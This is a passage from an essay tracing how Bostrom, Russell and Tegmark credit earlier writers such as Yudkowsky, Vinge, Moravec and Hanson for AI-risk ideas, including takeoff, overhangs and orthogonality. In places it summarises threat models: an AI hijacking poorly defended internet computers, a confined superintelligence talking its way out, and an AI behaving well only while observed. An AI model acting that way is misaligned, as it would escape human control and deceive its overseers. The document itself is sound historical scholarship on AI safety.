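Bostrom names Yudkowsky in this chapter too, introducing him as an AI theorist who has written extensively about the future of machine intelligence. He quotes Yudkowsky on the mistake of treating the village idiot and Einstein as the two ends of the scale of intelligence. The two men are almost at the same point on a scale that also includes mice and superintelligences. An AI might therefore seem to make little progress for years and then pass through the whole human range so quickly that everyone is surprised.

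Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, noticed this debt in his 2015 review of *Superintelligence* for the journal *Futures*, where he wrote that Bostrom follows Yudkowsky on the comparison. When he describes the earlier literature on long-term AI risk, he mentions conference papers (such as Omohundro's from 2008), edited volumes and journalistic books, but not blog posts or institute reports, where Yudkowsky had published most of his work.

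### The 2008 debate with Robin Hanson

Some of that work was a long exchange with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In late 2008, he and Yudkowsky argued on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they shared, about whether a single AI could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world. They later collected their posts in a book, published by MIRI, that also contains guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller.

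Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. He asked whether investors should believe such a company could outgrow the whole economy. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who hoped his team's inventions would make the team ever more inventive. The inventions were excellent, but they spread to everyone else, and the team did not take over the world. Hanson expected AI to follow the same pattern, with many firms sharing and trading their improvements.

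Yudkowsky thought that comparisons with past economic growth missed a new factor, which was that an AI could improve its own intelligence. Human engineers improve their tools, but their brains stay much the same. Each gain in an AI's intelligence would help produce the next, and he expected this process either to die out quickly or to accelerate explosively, with little chance of a steady pace in between.

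One reader wrote on an internet forum that many of the terms and arguments in Bostrom's chapter 4 come from Yudkowsky's side of this debate. The reader had assumed that Bostrom invented the terms, and was surprised to find "resource overhangs" explicitly defined in the older posts. Three terms from the chapter give a fair test of the reader's claim.

The term *overhang* supports this. In a December 2008 post, Yudkowsky described a resource overhang as a store of resources behind a locked door. An AI that opens the door gains all of them at once instead of building them up gradually. In his example, an AI running on a cluster of a thousand processors is improving so slowly that it expects its planned changes to take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet.

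Bostrom writes of a "hardware overhang", in which the software for human-level AI arrives after computers have become powerful enough to run it very fast or in many copies. He also considers a content overhang, since an AI that learned to read well could quickly absorb everything people have already put online. In both cases, a useful resource has built up and the AI gets all of it at once.

That doesn't prove that Bostrom took the word directly from Yudkowsky. By 2012, other writers at the institute were using "computing overhang" for the case where cheap computing power is available before the right software is. This is closer to Bostrom's hardware overhang than Yudkowsky's hijacked computers are. The same writers referred readers to forthcoming work by Bostrom for a fuller review of the subject. People in Oxford and at the institute were evidently reading one another's drafts, so the word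 could have reached chapter 4 by several routes.

The term *optimization power* only partly supports the claim. Yudkowsky used it for the ability to bring about unlikely outcomes that rank high in one's preferences. A chess champion has a lot of it in chess, because very few of the available moves lead to a win and the champion finds them. Bostrom uses it for the total effort that people and machines put into improving a particular system. He took a term already familiar in Yudkowsky's circle but changed its meaning so that he could use it as the numerator of a fraction.

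Bostrom's concept of *recalcitrance* counts against the claim. Yudkowsky had observed that improvements may be easy to find for a long time and then become hard, or the other way round, and he called this unevenness "roughness". Bostrom made the difficulty of improvement into a single quantity, recalcitrance, and spent much of the chapter estimating it for each route to superintelligence. One of those routes is whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in software, and its difficulties are quite different from those of an AI that rewrites its own code.

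Bostrom's arguments overlap with Yudkowsky's, as do his terms. Yudkowsky thought that a single insight could suddenly make many problems easier. Bostrom similarly suggests that if programmers take a long time to find one key idea, finding it could take an AI from below human level to far above it.

However, Bostrom organises the chapter around the two terms of his ratio, rather than around the cascades, cycles, insight and recursion that Yudkowsky used to explain sudden progress in the debate. He leaves to chapter 5 the question that most divided Hanson and Yudkowsky, whether one project would get far ahead of all the others.

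A member of an online reading group for *Superintelligence* found chapter 4 weak as an argument for a fast takeoff. He objected that overhangs happen only once and that people may already have used them up by the time human-level AI arrives. He thought Bostrom's conclusion had to depend on a huge increase in optimization power, first because a promising project attracts more people and money, and then because the AI takes over the work. If he is right, Bostrom's argument depends on the feedback from intelligence to further improvement rather than on the clearest verbal borrowing. Yudkowsky had defended the feedback idea against Hanson, but it goes back to Good.

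The forum reader was therefore right about "overhang" and partly right about "optimization power", but wrong if they meant that the chapter's framework came from the debate. Goertzel's broader claim, that Yudkowsky had all of Bostrom's main ideas first, needs evidence about dates and contacts as well as wording.

### Whose is the "hard takeoff"?

On page 144 of *Human Compatible*, Russell writes of "Bostrom's hard takeoff scenario", in which a machine's intelligence increases astronomically in days or weeks. He gives no note for the phrase.

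Bostrom's own term in chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* is "fast takeoff". Yudkowsky was already using the older term "hard takeoff" in 2001 for a rise from human-level intelligence or below to superintelligence within hours or days, and it was the title of the December 2008 post in which he defined resource overhangs. Vinge and other writers on the singularity used the phrase in the same decade, so Yudkowsky may not have been the first. But it was common among the people around him for more than ten years before Bostrom's book came out.

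Russell's time scale doesn't quite match Bostrom's either. A takeoff of two or three weeks is too long for Bostrom's fast category, which ends at days, and too short for his moderate one, which begins at months. During the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said that by "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Russell's "days or weeks" fits within that range.

The difference is too small to show that Russell had Yudkowsky's definition in mind. He was writing for a general audience and may have remembered the idea from Bostrom's book and the phrase from somewhere else. The two terms are easy to mix up. According to an AI safety textbook from CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, people often use "fast takeoff", "hard takeoff" and "FOOM" interchangeably. Yudkowsky popularized "FOOM" as a word for a sudden explosion in capability.

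Russell's phrase still misleads anyone who reads it as an account of where the term came from. The index makes this reading more likely. It lists both "hard takeoff scenario" and Bostrom for page 144 but has no entry for Yudkowsky, so a student who looked up the term would find only Bostrom's name.

Russell had no need to leave that impression, because he cites Yudkowsky's report on this subject, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013), in a note to the previous page (chapter 5, note 13). In the report, Yudkowsky considers how much extra intelligence a machine would gain by using its intelligence to improve itself. He argues that the evidence, including how human intelligence evolved, makes an explosion more plausible than Russell's arithmetic of diminishing returns would suggest. Russell doesn't mention that the report makes a case against his example.

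Russell credits Yudkowsky with "muddle", a term that hasn't caught on, but he credits Bostrom with "hard takeoff", which Yudkowsky was using thirteen years before Bostrom's book came out.

### The institute apart from its founder

In Russell's notes, readers can distinguish credit to the institute from credit to Yudkowsky. Russell also names Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute from 2011 to 2015, and several of its researchers.

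| Note in *Human Compatible* | Person | Institute named? | What Russell cites the work for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter 3, note 27 | Muehlhauser | No | Finding the original sources of old AI forecasts |
| Chapter 5, note 12 | Muehlhauser | No | The impact of Good's idea |
| Chapter 5, note 13 | Yudkowsky | Yes, as MIRI | More discussion of diminishing returns |
| Chapter 7, note 4 | Yudkowsky | Yes, as the Singularity Institute | The "same point" and the resemblance to the first principle |
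| Chapter 8, note 2 | Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski | Yes, as MIRI | Problems related to Russell's own proofs |
| Chapter 8, note 26 | Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares | Yes, as MIRI | How an intelligence explosion might happen safely |
| Chapter 8, note 27 | Fallenstein and Soares | No | The difficulty machines have in reasoning about themselves and their successors |
| Chapter 9, note 42 | Yudkowsky | Yes, as the Singularity Institute | The term "muddle" |

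The institute's name appears in five of these notes, two of which have nothing to do with Yudkowsky's own writing. In four of the five, the name is only part of the publication details. In the other, note 2 of chapter 8, Russell himself writes that a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute "poses many related issues". He cites the institute's researchers as colleagues working on a current technical problem. He doesn't mention in any of these notes that the institute had been working on the danger since the early 2000s.

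Russell cites two papers by Fallenstein and Soares, one published as an institute report and the other in conference proceedings. He follows the usual form for each, so the institute's name appears only in the note for the report.

On page 143, Russell writes that the possibility of an intelligence explosion "is often cited as the main source of risk to humanity from AI", but he doesn't say in the text who cites it. In note 12, he illustrates the idea's impact with Muehlhauser's remark that "Good's paragraph ran over me like a train". The remark comes from *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, which Muehlhauser wrote while he was the institute's director and which the institute later published as a book. Russell gives only the work's title and web address.

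Muehlhauser was running the Singularity Institute, which did more than any other organisation to keep Good's argument in circulation, but a reader of this note would think he was just someone impressed by a paper from 1965. Russell is much warmer in the book's only other note about him, in chapter 3. He says he is "indebted to him" for tracking down the sources of old predictions, and cites a report that Muehlhauser later wrote for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organisation. Neither note connects Muehlhauser with the institute.

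Bostrom's readers have a similar difficulty, though his bibliography helps. It lists at least six works by Yudkowsky, including three reports published by the institute, on Friendly AI (2001), extrapolated volition (2004) and intelligence explosions (2013). The institute also published Carl Shulman's 2010 reports, including one on Omohundro's drives, so counting only Yudkowsky's entries would miss some of Bostrom's debt to it. Bostrom also quotes, in chapters 4 and 6, a chapter Yudkowsky wrote for Oxford University Press, which a count of the institute's publications would leave out.

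Works published by the institute don't always give its view. It published Hanson's half of the 2008 debate, although he was arguing against its founder's position.

When Bostrom introduces Yudkowsky as an AI theorist in chapter 4, he doesn't say where Yudkowsky works. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which the two had written together, lists their affiliations under the title as the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Academic chapters normally list their authors' employers, but the author of a book can choose how to describe someone he quotes.

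The institute promoted Bostrom's book. It produced a reading guide, and a weekly online group worked through the chapters in order. *Superintelligence 8*, the group's post on cognitive superpowers, refers readers to that guide for the schedule. Many people who joined the group would have learned of the institute's connection to the subject from the guide rather than from Bostrom's main text.

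## How do they credit Vinge and Moravec?

Bostrom names both Vernor Vinge and Hans Moravec in the main text of *Superintelligence*. Tegmark credits Moravec for the metaphor behind one of the main images in *Life 3.0*. In *Human Compatible*, Russell names Moravec only to reject his view and cites nothing by Vinge. All three authors trace the idea of an intelligence explosion to I. J. Good's 1965 paper.

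Vinge and Moravec both mixed warnings with forecasts and hopes, so an author could cite either man prominently without crediting him for his warnings.

### What Vinge argued

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence was created before 2005 or after 2030.

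He listed four ways it could happen:

1. Engineers build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. A large computer network "wakes up", together with its users, as a superhuman intelligence.
3. People become so closely linked to their computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates on hardware trends. He expected progress to speed up sharply once superhuman minds existed. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. Vinge expected superhuman minds to make another jump of that kind. Someone could accept this forecast and still look forward to the result.

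Vinge thought science-fiction writers had noticed early that they couldn't predict what would come after the singularity, because they try to write specific stories about future technology and their most careful extrapolations now ended in something unknowable. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human history, but Vinge believed he meant ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essential part. A limit to prediction makes any promise of safety harder to believe, though it isn't in itself a reason to expect harm.

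Vinge's argument about danger is mostly a reply to Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, who thought people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them or building rules into them. Vinge answered the idea of confinement with his thought experiment about the fast-thinking prisoner who talks his way out. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, so people competing with one another would favour the more dangerous versions. He thought competition would also defeat a ban, because every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

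Vinge thought human extinction was one possible result, and perhaps not the most frightening. He also imagined minds of roughly human ability being used as parts of larger systems, where some of these minds would do nothing but process signals.

Vinge also hoped that people might become their own successors through what he called intelligence amplification, in which computers extend human abilities instead of replacing them. He thought this was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone, but he was not convinced it was safer. He reasoned that humans have evolved to treat competition as deadly, and that a machine built from scratch might be kinder.

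Vinge said that a superhuman machine would not be our tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees", but he did not explain why it would act against us. Bostrom and Russell make the same kind of comparison with gorillas, and they add an account of the machine's goals.

### What Moravec argued

Moravec's forecasts rest on an estimate of how much computing power a machine would need to match a person. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, because engineers understood its work well enough to compare it with a robot's vision program. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

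10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Scaling up the retina's processing by that factor gives about 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain, and Moravec expected cheap machines to reach that level in the 2020s.

The calculation assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per gram as the retina. Vinge reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop agreed with an earlier estimate of Moravec's, which put hardware as powerful as the brain ten to forty years away, but that a minority suspected single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed. If the minority were right, the computers of the time might have been too weak by a factor of ten billion.

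In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a web page about his book *Robot*, Moravec used chess to support his estimate of human computing power. He noted that chess machines reached world-champion level with about one-thirtieth of that estimate, and found it plausible that Garry Kasparov applied his brain to chess with one-thirtieth efficiency. This is weak support, because he had no separate way to measure Kasparov's efficiency.

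In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) also likened industrial machines without computers to single-celled organisms, and the best computer-controlled robots of the day to the simpler invertebrates. He thought a thousandfold increase in computer power over the next decade should make reptile-like senses and movement possible.

Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would outcompete us. Readers who want humans to stay in charge will see this as a risk argument, but Moravec did not treat the outcome as a disaster to prevent. As the title suggests, he thought of the machines as humanity's children, who would inherit the future and carry on what people had begun.

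### Why Bostrom avoids the word "singularity"

Early in chapter 1 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that the idea of a technological singularity has become widely popular, starting with Vinge's "seminal essay" and continuing with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others. He says he won't use the word "singularity" because people have given it many different meanings and it has picked up "techno-utopian" associations. He wants more precise terms, and says the related idea that interests him is the intelligence explosion. A few pages later he quotes Good's 1965 passage and suggests that Good may have been the first to set out the essentials of that scenario.

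Bostrom drops Vinge's word but still names him. The credit is generously worded, but it is for popularizing an idea rather than for making an argument about danger.

Bostrom also had a substantive reason to avoid the word, since he had never accepted Vinge's limit to prediction. He said so in a 1998 online discussion of Vinge's concept, reprinted in a 2013 book on transhumanism. He argued that a superintelligence would probably spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that people might predict much more if they knew what values its makers would give it.

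Others made similar objections. In one post collected in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, a participant grants that we may be like ants to superhuman minds, but argues that creatures far simpler than us do well by anticipating the few parts of human behaviour that matter to them. The participant suggests that we might also reach some simple conclusions about what superhuman minds will do, without following their thoughts.

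Bostrom builds on this possibility in chapter 7 of *Superintelligence*. He lists three things from which we can predict something about a superintelligence's behaviour: the goals its designers gave it, the human mind it was copied from, if there was one, and the instrumental goals that almost any agent would share. Such predictions would be impossible if Vinge were entirely right about the limit to prediction, so Bostrom had to reject that limit to make his case.

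### The routes to superintelligence

Bostrom is closer to Vinge in chapter 2, where he describes five paths to superintelligence: AI, whole brain emulation, improvements to biological brains, links between brains and computers, and better networks and organisations. All but whole brain emulation match Vinge's list. Moravec had described emulation in *Mind Children*, where a robot surgeon replaces a brain with a simulation, layer by layer.

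Bostrom names Vinge for one of the four routes, in which the internet becomes a single superintelligent mind. He notes that Vinge's "influential 1993 essay" included this route and credits the essay with coining the term "technological singularity". Bostrom is sceptical of the idea in its simplest form. He thinks it more plausible that many people improve the network over many years until some last addition makes it intelligent.

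The overlap in the other three routes is weaker evidence of borrowing. Anyone who asked how to get more intelligence than people now have would probably think of better machines, better brains and some combination of the two. Vinge and Bostrom also rank the routes differently. Vinge thought that people with computers would reach superhuman intelligence more easily than computers alone, whereas Bostrom thinks brain implants are unlikely to lead to superintelligence and expects machines to go much further than improved brains.

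Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from a "strong" form that is better in kind. He pointed out that a dog's mind running at high speed might never arrive at a human insight. In chapter 3, Bostrom makes much the same distinction between speed superintelligence and quality superintelligence, but adds a collective form made up of many smaller minds.

### Moravec's argument from evolution

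Moravec also appears in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom discusses whether human-level AI is possible and how soon it could come. Bostrom credits Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers with the argument that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He quotes Moravec, writing in 1976, on the parallel with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it.

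Bostrom accepts only part of this. Engineers have matched evolution at flight but not at self-repair or immune defence, so success in one area doesn't guarantee success in another. He also calculates how much computing power it would take to repeat evolution by brute force, and concludes that this would remain out of reach even if hardware kept improving at its historical rate for another century. Engineers would have to greatly reduce the computation by leaving out what evolution wasted.

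His other objection is that our existence doesn't show that intelligence was likely to evolve. Even if it evolves on only one planet in a billion billion, all the beings who ask how hard it was to evolve will live on the planets where it did.

The hardware estimate mattered more in Bostrom's earlier work. In "How Long Before Superintelligence?" (1998), he used Moravec's extrapolation from the retina as one of his figures for the brain's computing power. In both works he cites Moravec on whether and when machines could match people, not on whether they would be dangerous.

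### Tegmark's flooded landscape

In chapter 2 of *Life 3.0*, Tegmark uses an image that Moravec described in 1998. In it, human abilities form a landscape, and the harder an ability is for computers, the higher it sits. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, chess is in the foothills, and locomotion and social interaction are among the peaks. Rising water represents the growing abilities of computers. Moravec said the water had reached the foothills, and he expected it to cover the peaks within another half century.

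Tegmark quotes Moravec's passage at length and writes that he loves the metaphor and has "taken the liberty to illustrate it". His caption calls the picture an "Illustration of Hans Moravec's 'landscape of human competence'", so no reader of the chapter could take the metaphor for his own. *AI: The Great Flood*, a page on the LifeArchitect website, reproduces the caption and traces the metaphor to Moravec's 1998 article. According to Carnegie Mellon's publication record, Moravec first published the article in the *Journal of Transhumanism*, so Tegmark was willing to credit work from outside the established journals.

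In Moravec's metaphor, the water rises steadily and people have time to see it coming. Tegmark brings the picture closer to a risk argument by adding a critical level, at which machines become able to design AI. Once the water reaches that level, machines no longer need people to improve them, and the water may quickly cover whatever land is left. Tegmark calls this the idea of the singularity but doesn't name Vinge.

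In his chapter 1 glossary, Tegmark defines "singularity" simply as an intelligence explosion. This leaves out the limit to prediction, which was also part of what Vinge meant. Tegmark quotes Good to explain the explosion in his opening story, where the secret team makes its AI good at programming because they believe Good's 1965 argument. Tegmark thus uses the word Vinge popularized for an idea Good had first. He may name Vinge elsewhere in the book, but he doesn't say in these passages where the word came from.

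Tegmark returns to Moravec in chapter 5, which sets out a range of possible futures. In one of them, called "descendants", machines gently replace people, who regard them as worthy successors. Tegmark makes the case for this future by quoting Moravec's *Mind Children*, which describes humans as aged parents who silently fade away. He presents it as an outcome that some people would welcome and asks readers whether they would.

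### Russell's rejection of Moravec

Russell is less patient with Moravec. In *Human Compatible*, he lists four responses to the anxiety about superhuman machines: give up AI research, deny the risk, reduce it through better design, or resign ourselves to handing over the future. He says resignation seems the worst of the four and often comes with the view that machines more intelligent than us deserve to inherit the planet. He names Moravec as a promoter of that view.

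Russell replies that value, for humans, depends mainly on conscious experience. If no humans remain, and no other conscious beings whose experience matters to us, nothing of value is happening, however clever the machines are. This is a strong objection to a future of unconscious machines, but it is less effective against Moravec, who thought a human mind could continue in a machine. To answer him fully, Russell would need to show that such machines would not be conscious, or that their experience should not matter to us.

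Russell's note cites *Mind Children* and *Robot* "for a view of AI in which humans become irrelevant". This is accurate, but it leaves out Moravec's warning that the machines would threaten our existence and his reason for thinking that people had little choice. Russell is closer to Moravec on the second point than Russell's rejection of his view suggests. He also thinks people are unlikely to abandon AI research, because they would have to give up too much.

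Russell also does not use Moravec as a source for forecasts. He refers readers to a 2001 essay by Kurzweil for a chart comparing computer power with brain power (chapter 3, note 32), although Moravec had been making such comparisons for decades.

### Vinge's name in a title

Vinge's name occurs once in Russell's notes, but only as an adjective. Note 26 of chapter 8 cites "Vingean reflection", Fallenstein and Soares's report, which Russell uses as a source on safe intelligence explosions. Vingean reflection is the problem of reasoning about an agent more intelligent than yourself, whose exact actions you can't predict.

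The problem is important to Russell's own discussion. He imagines a robot, Robbie Mark I, that knows what its owner wants and builds a better robot, Mark II, to serve her. Mark II is more advanced by assumption, so Mark I can't answer every question about how its successor will behave. This is Vinge's limit to prediction, applied to the design of a machine instead of the history of civilisation. Russell may have taken it from the institute's researchers without thinking of Vinge at all. They had credited Vinge in their title, but only a reader who already knew his name would recognise the credit.

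### Does citing Good make Vinge unnecessary?

An author who wants to credit the first person to describe machines designing better machines can cite Good without citing Vinge. Vinge himself quotes the same passage from Good on the intelligence explosion, and says that Good captured "the essence of the runaway". Russell calls Good's paper the original source of the idea, and Good's prediction one of the driving forces behind current concern.

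Vinge complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". That is fair to the 1965 paper, in which Good mentions control only when he says the machine will be our last invention "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell us how to control it. Vinge asked what happens if it isn't docile. He argued that confinement would fail, that competition would defeat bans and safety rules, and that extinction was possible. By 1970 Good had written about machines replacing their operators, but anyone who cites only the 1965 paper leaves that out as well.

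Whether it is fair to leave Vinge out depends on which argument the author is using. In his pages on the intelligence explosion, Russell owes Vinge nothing that he doesn't also owe Good. His discussion of keeping an AI in a box is different, because in 1993 Vinge had already argued against relying on confinement. In a note on systems confined to answering questions, Russell recommends a 2012 article by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. Its analysis is more careful than Vinge's, but a reader who follows the reference may think the problem is about twenty years newer than it is.

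When Russell quotes Good, he includes the remark that it is curious how seldom people make this point "outside science fiction". Vinge, a science-fiction writer, leaves that sentence out of his own quotation.

### Is Moravec cited only for forecasts and a view to reject?

This description fits the passages above fairly well. Bostrom cites Moravec on whether human-level AI is feasible, Tegmark cites him on the advance of computers and on a future in which people fade away, and Russell cites him for a position that Russell thinks is mistaken. None of them credits him in these passages with the argument that machines would threaten people by outcompeting them, though he had published it with Harvard University Press in 1988.

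Moravec's post at Carnegie Mellon might explain why they were comfortable naming him, but it explains little about what they name him for. Vinge also had a university post, in mathematics at San Diego State University, but Tegmark and Russell give him less space than they give Good in their passages on the intelligence explosion. Russell uses Kurzweil for the hardware comparison, though Moravec, a roboticist, would have been the more academic choice.

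The content of Moravec's work is a better explanation. He gave numbers and memorable images for the rise of machines, which other writers could use whether or not they shared his hopes. He said much less about why a particular machine would resist its owners or how engineers might prevent it, and he did not think humans being replaced was the worst thing that could happen. Vinge had already used Moravec's work this way in 1993, when he cited *Mind Children* for the trend in computer hardware and made the argument about danger himself.

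## Did the authors reach the arguments independently?

Bostrom reached one central argument, the orthogonality thesis, independently. He was defending an early form of it in 1998, while Yudkowsky still rejected it. Most of the other arguments are harder to attribute to one person. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been exchanging ideas for more than fifteen years when *Superintelligence* came out. Russell's textbook cited Yudkowsky and Omohundro nine years before *Human Compatible*, and Tegmark took up the subject among people who already knew it well.

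### What would count as evidence?

Dates are the best evidence of whether authors reached an argument independently. An author who states an argument first can't have taken it from someone who states it later, though both may have learned it from a third person. Documented contact, such as joint authorship, is weaker evidence.

Two people who warn that a machine might do what we ask instead of what we want will probably use similar words, even if neither got the idea from the other. A shared coined word, odd example or mistake is better evidence that they did not reach the argument independently.

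An author may also have reached the conclusion independently, for example through a technical problem he was already working on. His earlier publications are better evidence of this than his later account, because people forget where they first heard an idea.

### Goertzel's case

Goertzel headed one section of his 2015 review "Scratch the surface of Bostrom, find Yudkowsky". In a 2010 article, the philosopher David Chalmers had given a rigorous form to arguments about the singularity that Vinge and Kurzweil had made more casually, and Goertzel thought *Superintelligence* did the same for Yudkowsky's. He wrote that, with "only mild oversimplification", the book combined Bostrom's skill at analysis and communication with Yudkowsky's creative ideas, but then admitted that this wasn't quite fair to Bostrom.

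Goertzel is a useful witness because he knew both Bostrom and Yudkowsky, had organised a conference at Oxford with Bostrom in 2012, and thought both men exaggerated the danger. In the body of his review, he claims that Yudkowsky had stated every one of the big ideas before Bostrom's book. In the abstract, he makes the weaker claim that nearly all the core ideas had appeared in Yudkowsky's thinking "previously or concurrently", which allows that the two men developed some of them at the same time.

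He also gives little evidence about dates. He reviews Yudkowsky's *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a 2015 collection of older blog posts, without comparing the posts' dates with those of Bostrom's papers. He says he already knew most of the themes in *Superintelligence* from those papers. But he traces Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals to Omohundro, so by his own account at least one of the big ideas has a source other than Bostrom.

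Yudkowsky does have an early date for the intelligence explosion. In the passage Goertzel quotes from "Staring into the Singularity", which Yudkowsky first wrote in 1996, computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and AIs take over the work once they match people. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The total time is

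2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

which means that speed would become infinite after four years if nothing got in the way. Yudkowsky wrote this two years before Bostrom published "How Long Before Superintelligence?". But both men inherited the idea from Good, and the mathematician Ray Solomonoff had published a similar calculation in 1985.

### The exchange of December 1998

A commenter on an online forum has argued that Yudkowsky got some of his ideas from Bostrom, disputing the view that Bostrom's ideas came from Yudkowsky. The commenter's main evidence is a discussion on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped to use technology to extend human life and abilities. Bostrom was then 25 and working at the London School of Economics, and Yudkowsky was 19.

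The commenter dates Bostrom's message to 6 December 1998, but that is the date of Yudkowsky's reply (Yudkowsky 1998), which quotes Bostrom at length. Bostrom must therefore have written his message that day or a little earlier.

The two were discussing how hard people should push for superintelligence, and whether people had a moral duty to make sure that those then alive survived its arrival. Yudkowsky thought people could leave such questions to the superintelligences. He argued that if something was truly the moral thing to do, the superintelligences would be bound by the same reasoning.

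Bostrom replied that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral". He said that some very intelligent people are very wicked, and he didn't see why this should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He granted that a sufficiently intelligent mind would recognise good and bad, but thought it might not be motivated to act on that knowledge. He therefore argued that people should build strong moral drives into superintelligences, preferably as part of a moral system that placed great value on human survival.

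Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He wanted programmers to make an AI that looked for correct answers to moral questions, instead of giving it answers they had chosen. He compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop or divert. In his reply the next day, Bostrom (1998) proposed that people climb aboard as early as possible and try to get into the driver's seat.

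Bostrom claimed in 1998 that great intelligence doesn't guarantee good motives. This is narrower than the orthogonality thesis, which he named later and which holds that an intelligent agent could have more or less any final goal. But his 1998 argument already takes the thesis's central step of separating what an agent knows from what it wants.

Bostrom didn't need Yudkowsky for that step. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone can't move anyone to act, and philosophers still debate whether a person can sincerely judge something to be right and feel no motivation to do it. Bostrom would have met these ideas in any education in moral philosophy. The date and the likely source therefore both suggest that he derived the argument independently, and he deserves the credit for bringing it into the debate with Yudkowsky.

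The commenter goes further and claims that Yudkowsky got the idea from Bostrom. The exchange doesn't prove this, because Yudkowsky rejected the argument when he heard it. By 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI*, he was treating benevolence as something designers have to produce. He later described his change of mind in a series of autobiographical posts, from which one reader dates his full conversion to about 2003. Bostrom may have prompted him to reconsider, but Yudkowsky had several years to reach the view through his own work or through arguments with other people.

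### What Yudkowsky saw first

Yudkowsky's answer to Bostrom also contains an argument that reappears in *Superintelligence*. He asked Bostrom to define "human" for an AI that placed great value on human survival. He warned that an AI with too rigid a definition might keep a person alive for billions of years and forbid every change to that person's mind, even one that would relieve boredom, and said he would prefer a quick death.

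In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls it "perverse instantiation" when a machine achieves its stated goal in a way its makers would hate. In one of his examples, an AI whose goal is to make us smile paralyses our facial muscles into constant smiles. Yudkowsky had described the same kind of failure to him sixteen years earlier.

Bostrom gave the objection little weight in 1998. He conceded, in cruder terms, that people might be doomed if they got the moral system wrong, but he thought the risk of Yudkowsky's nightmare was "pretty slim" and that safeguards could reduce it further. He suggested, for example, a clause allowing humans or their descendants to overrule the AI's other laws by democratic decision.

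Bostrom was still optimistic two months later. *Posthuman mind control* (Brown, 1999) quotes him as writing that people could easily avoid unintended consequences by giving a superintelligence the desire to interpret its values as its creators intended. He even thought superintelligence made the problem easier, because people could then state the values in ordinary language. Brown argued in the same message that a set of moral principles doesn't settle what a machine will decide to do.

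Bostrom was also less worried about AIs of roughly human ability. He thought confining them or having a group of people watch them closely would be enough. Yudkowsky (1999) quoted this in *Posthuman mind control* and objected that the goals people gave such an AI would still have to last until it was far beyond human ability, and afterwards.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom spends chapter 12 on the difficulty of giving a machine the values its makers intend. He also argues that good behaviour under observation doesn't prove an AI safe. His views on both points had changed a lot since 1999. Yudkowsky plausibly helped to change his mind, since he had objected directly to Bostrom's view on the first point and went on working on the problem.

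Bostrom could also have learned from Norbert Wiener that a misstated purpose is dangerous. In a note to chapter 1, he quotes Wiener's 1960 warning that we had "better be quite sure" the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire. But Bostrom had heard the argument from Yudkowsky and resisted it, so he can hardly have derived it independently of him.

### How much of the argument about instrumental goals did Bostrom already have?

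Bostrom credits Omohundro's papers as pioneering, yet he had worked out parts of the argument himself by 1999. Yudkowsky had suspected that superintelligences wouldn't have goal systems. In *Posthuman mind control* (1999), Bostrom answered that intelligent behaviour means purposeful action, so any system that behaves intelligently must have goals. He distinguished goals from emotions with the example of a shrewd military commander who feels nothing but still wants to defeat the enemy.

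On 1 March, Bostrom argued that rational agents don't normally choose to change their fundamental values. They may revise lesser values, but they judge each revision by the more fundamental ones. This is close to the reasoning behind goal-content integrity, and he wrote it eight years before Omohundro's first paper on the subject.

Two days later, Bostrom illustrated his distinction with an imaginary on-screen robot called RatioBot. It has a list that gives a number to every possible state of its world. It simulates every sequence of ten moves it could make next, then carries out the one that leads to the state with the highest number. RatioBotII has an extra module that looks further ahead and picks subgoals for the ten-move planner to aim at. Bostrom called the numbers on the list the robot's fundamental values and the subgoals its "intermediary goals". In *Superintelligence*, he calls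 them final and instrumental goals.

He hadn't yet claimed that robots with very different lists would choose many of the same subgoals. Those shared subgoals are what make a harmless final goal dangerous. When he wrote in March 1999 about AIs that might wipe out humanity and take its resources, he expected them to get their selfish values through evolution, whereas Omohundro's chess robot needs no such values.

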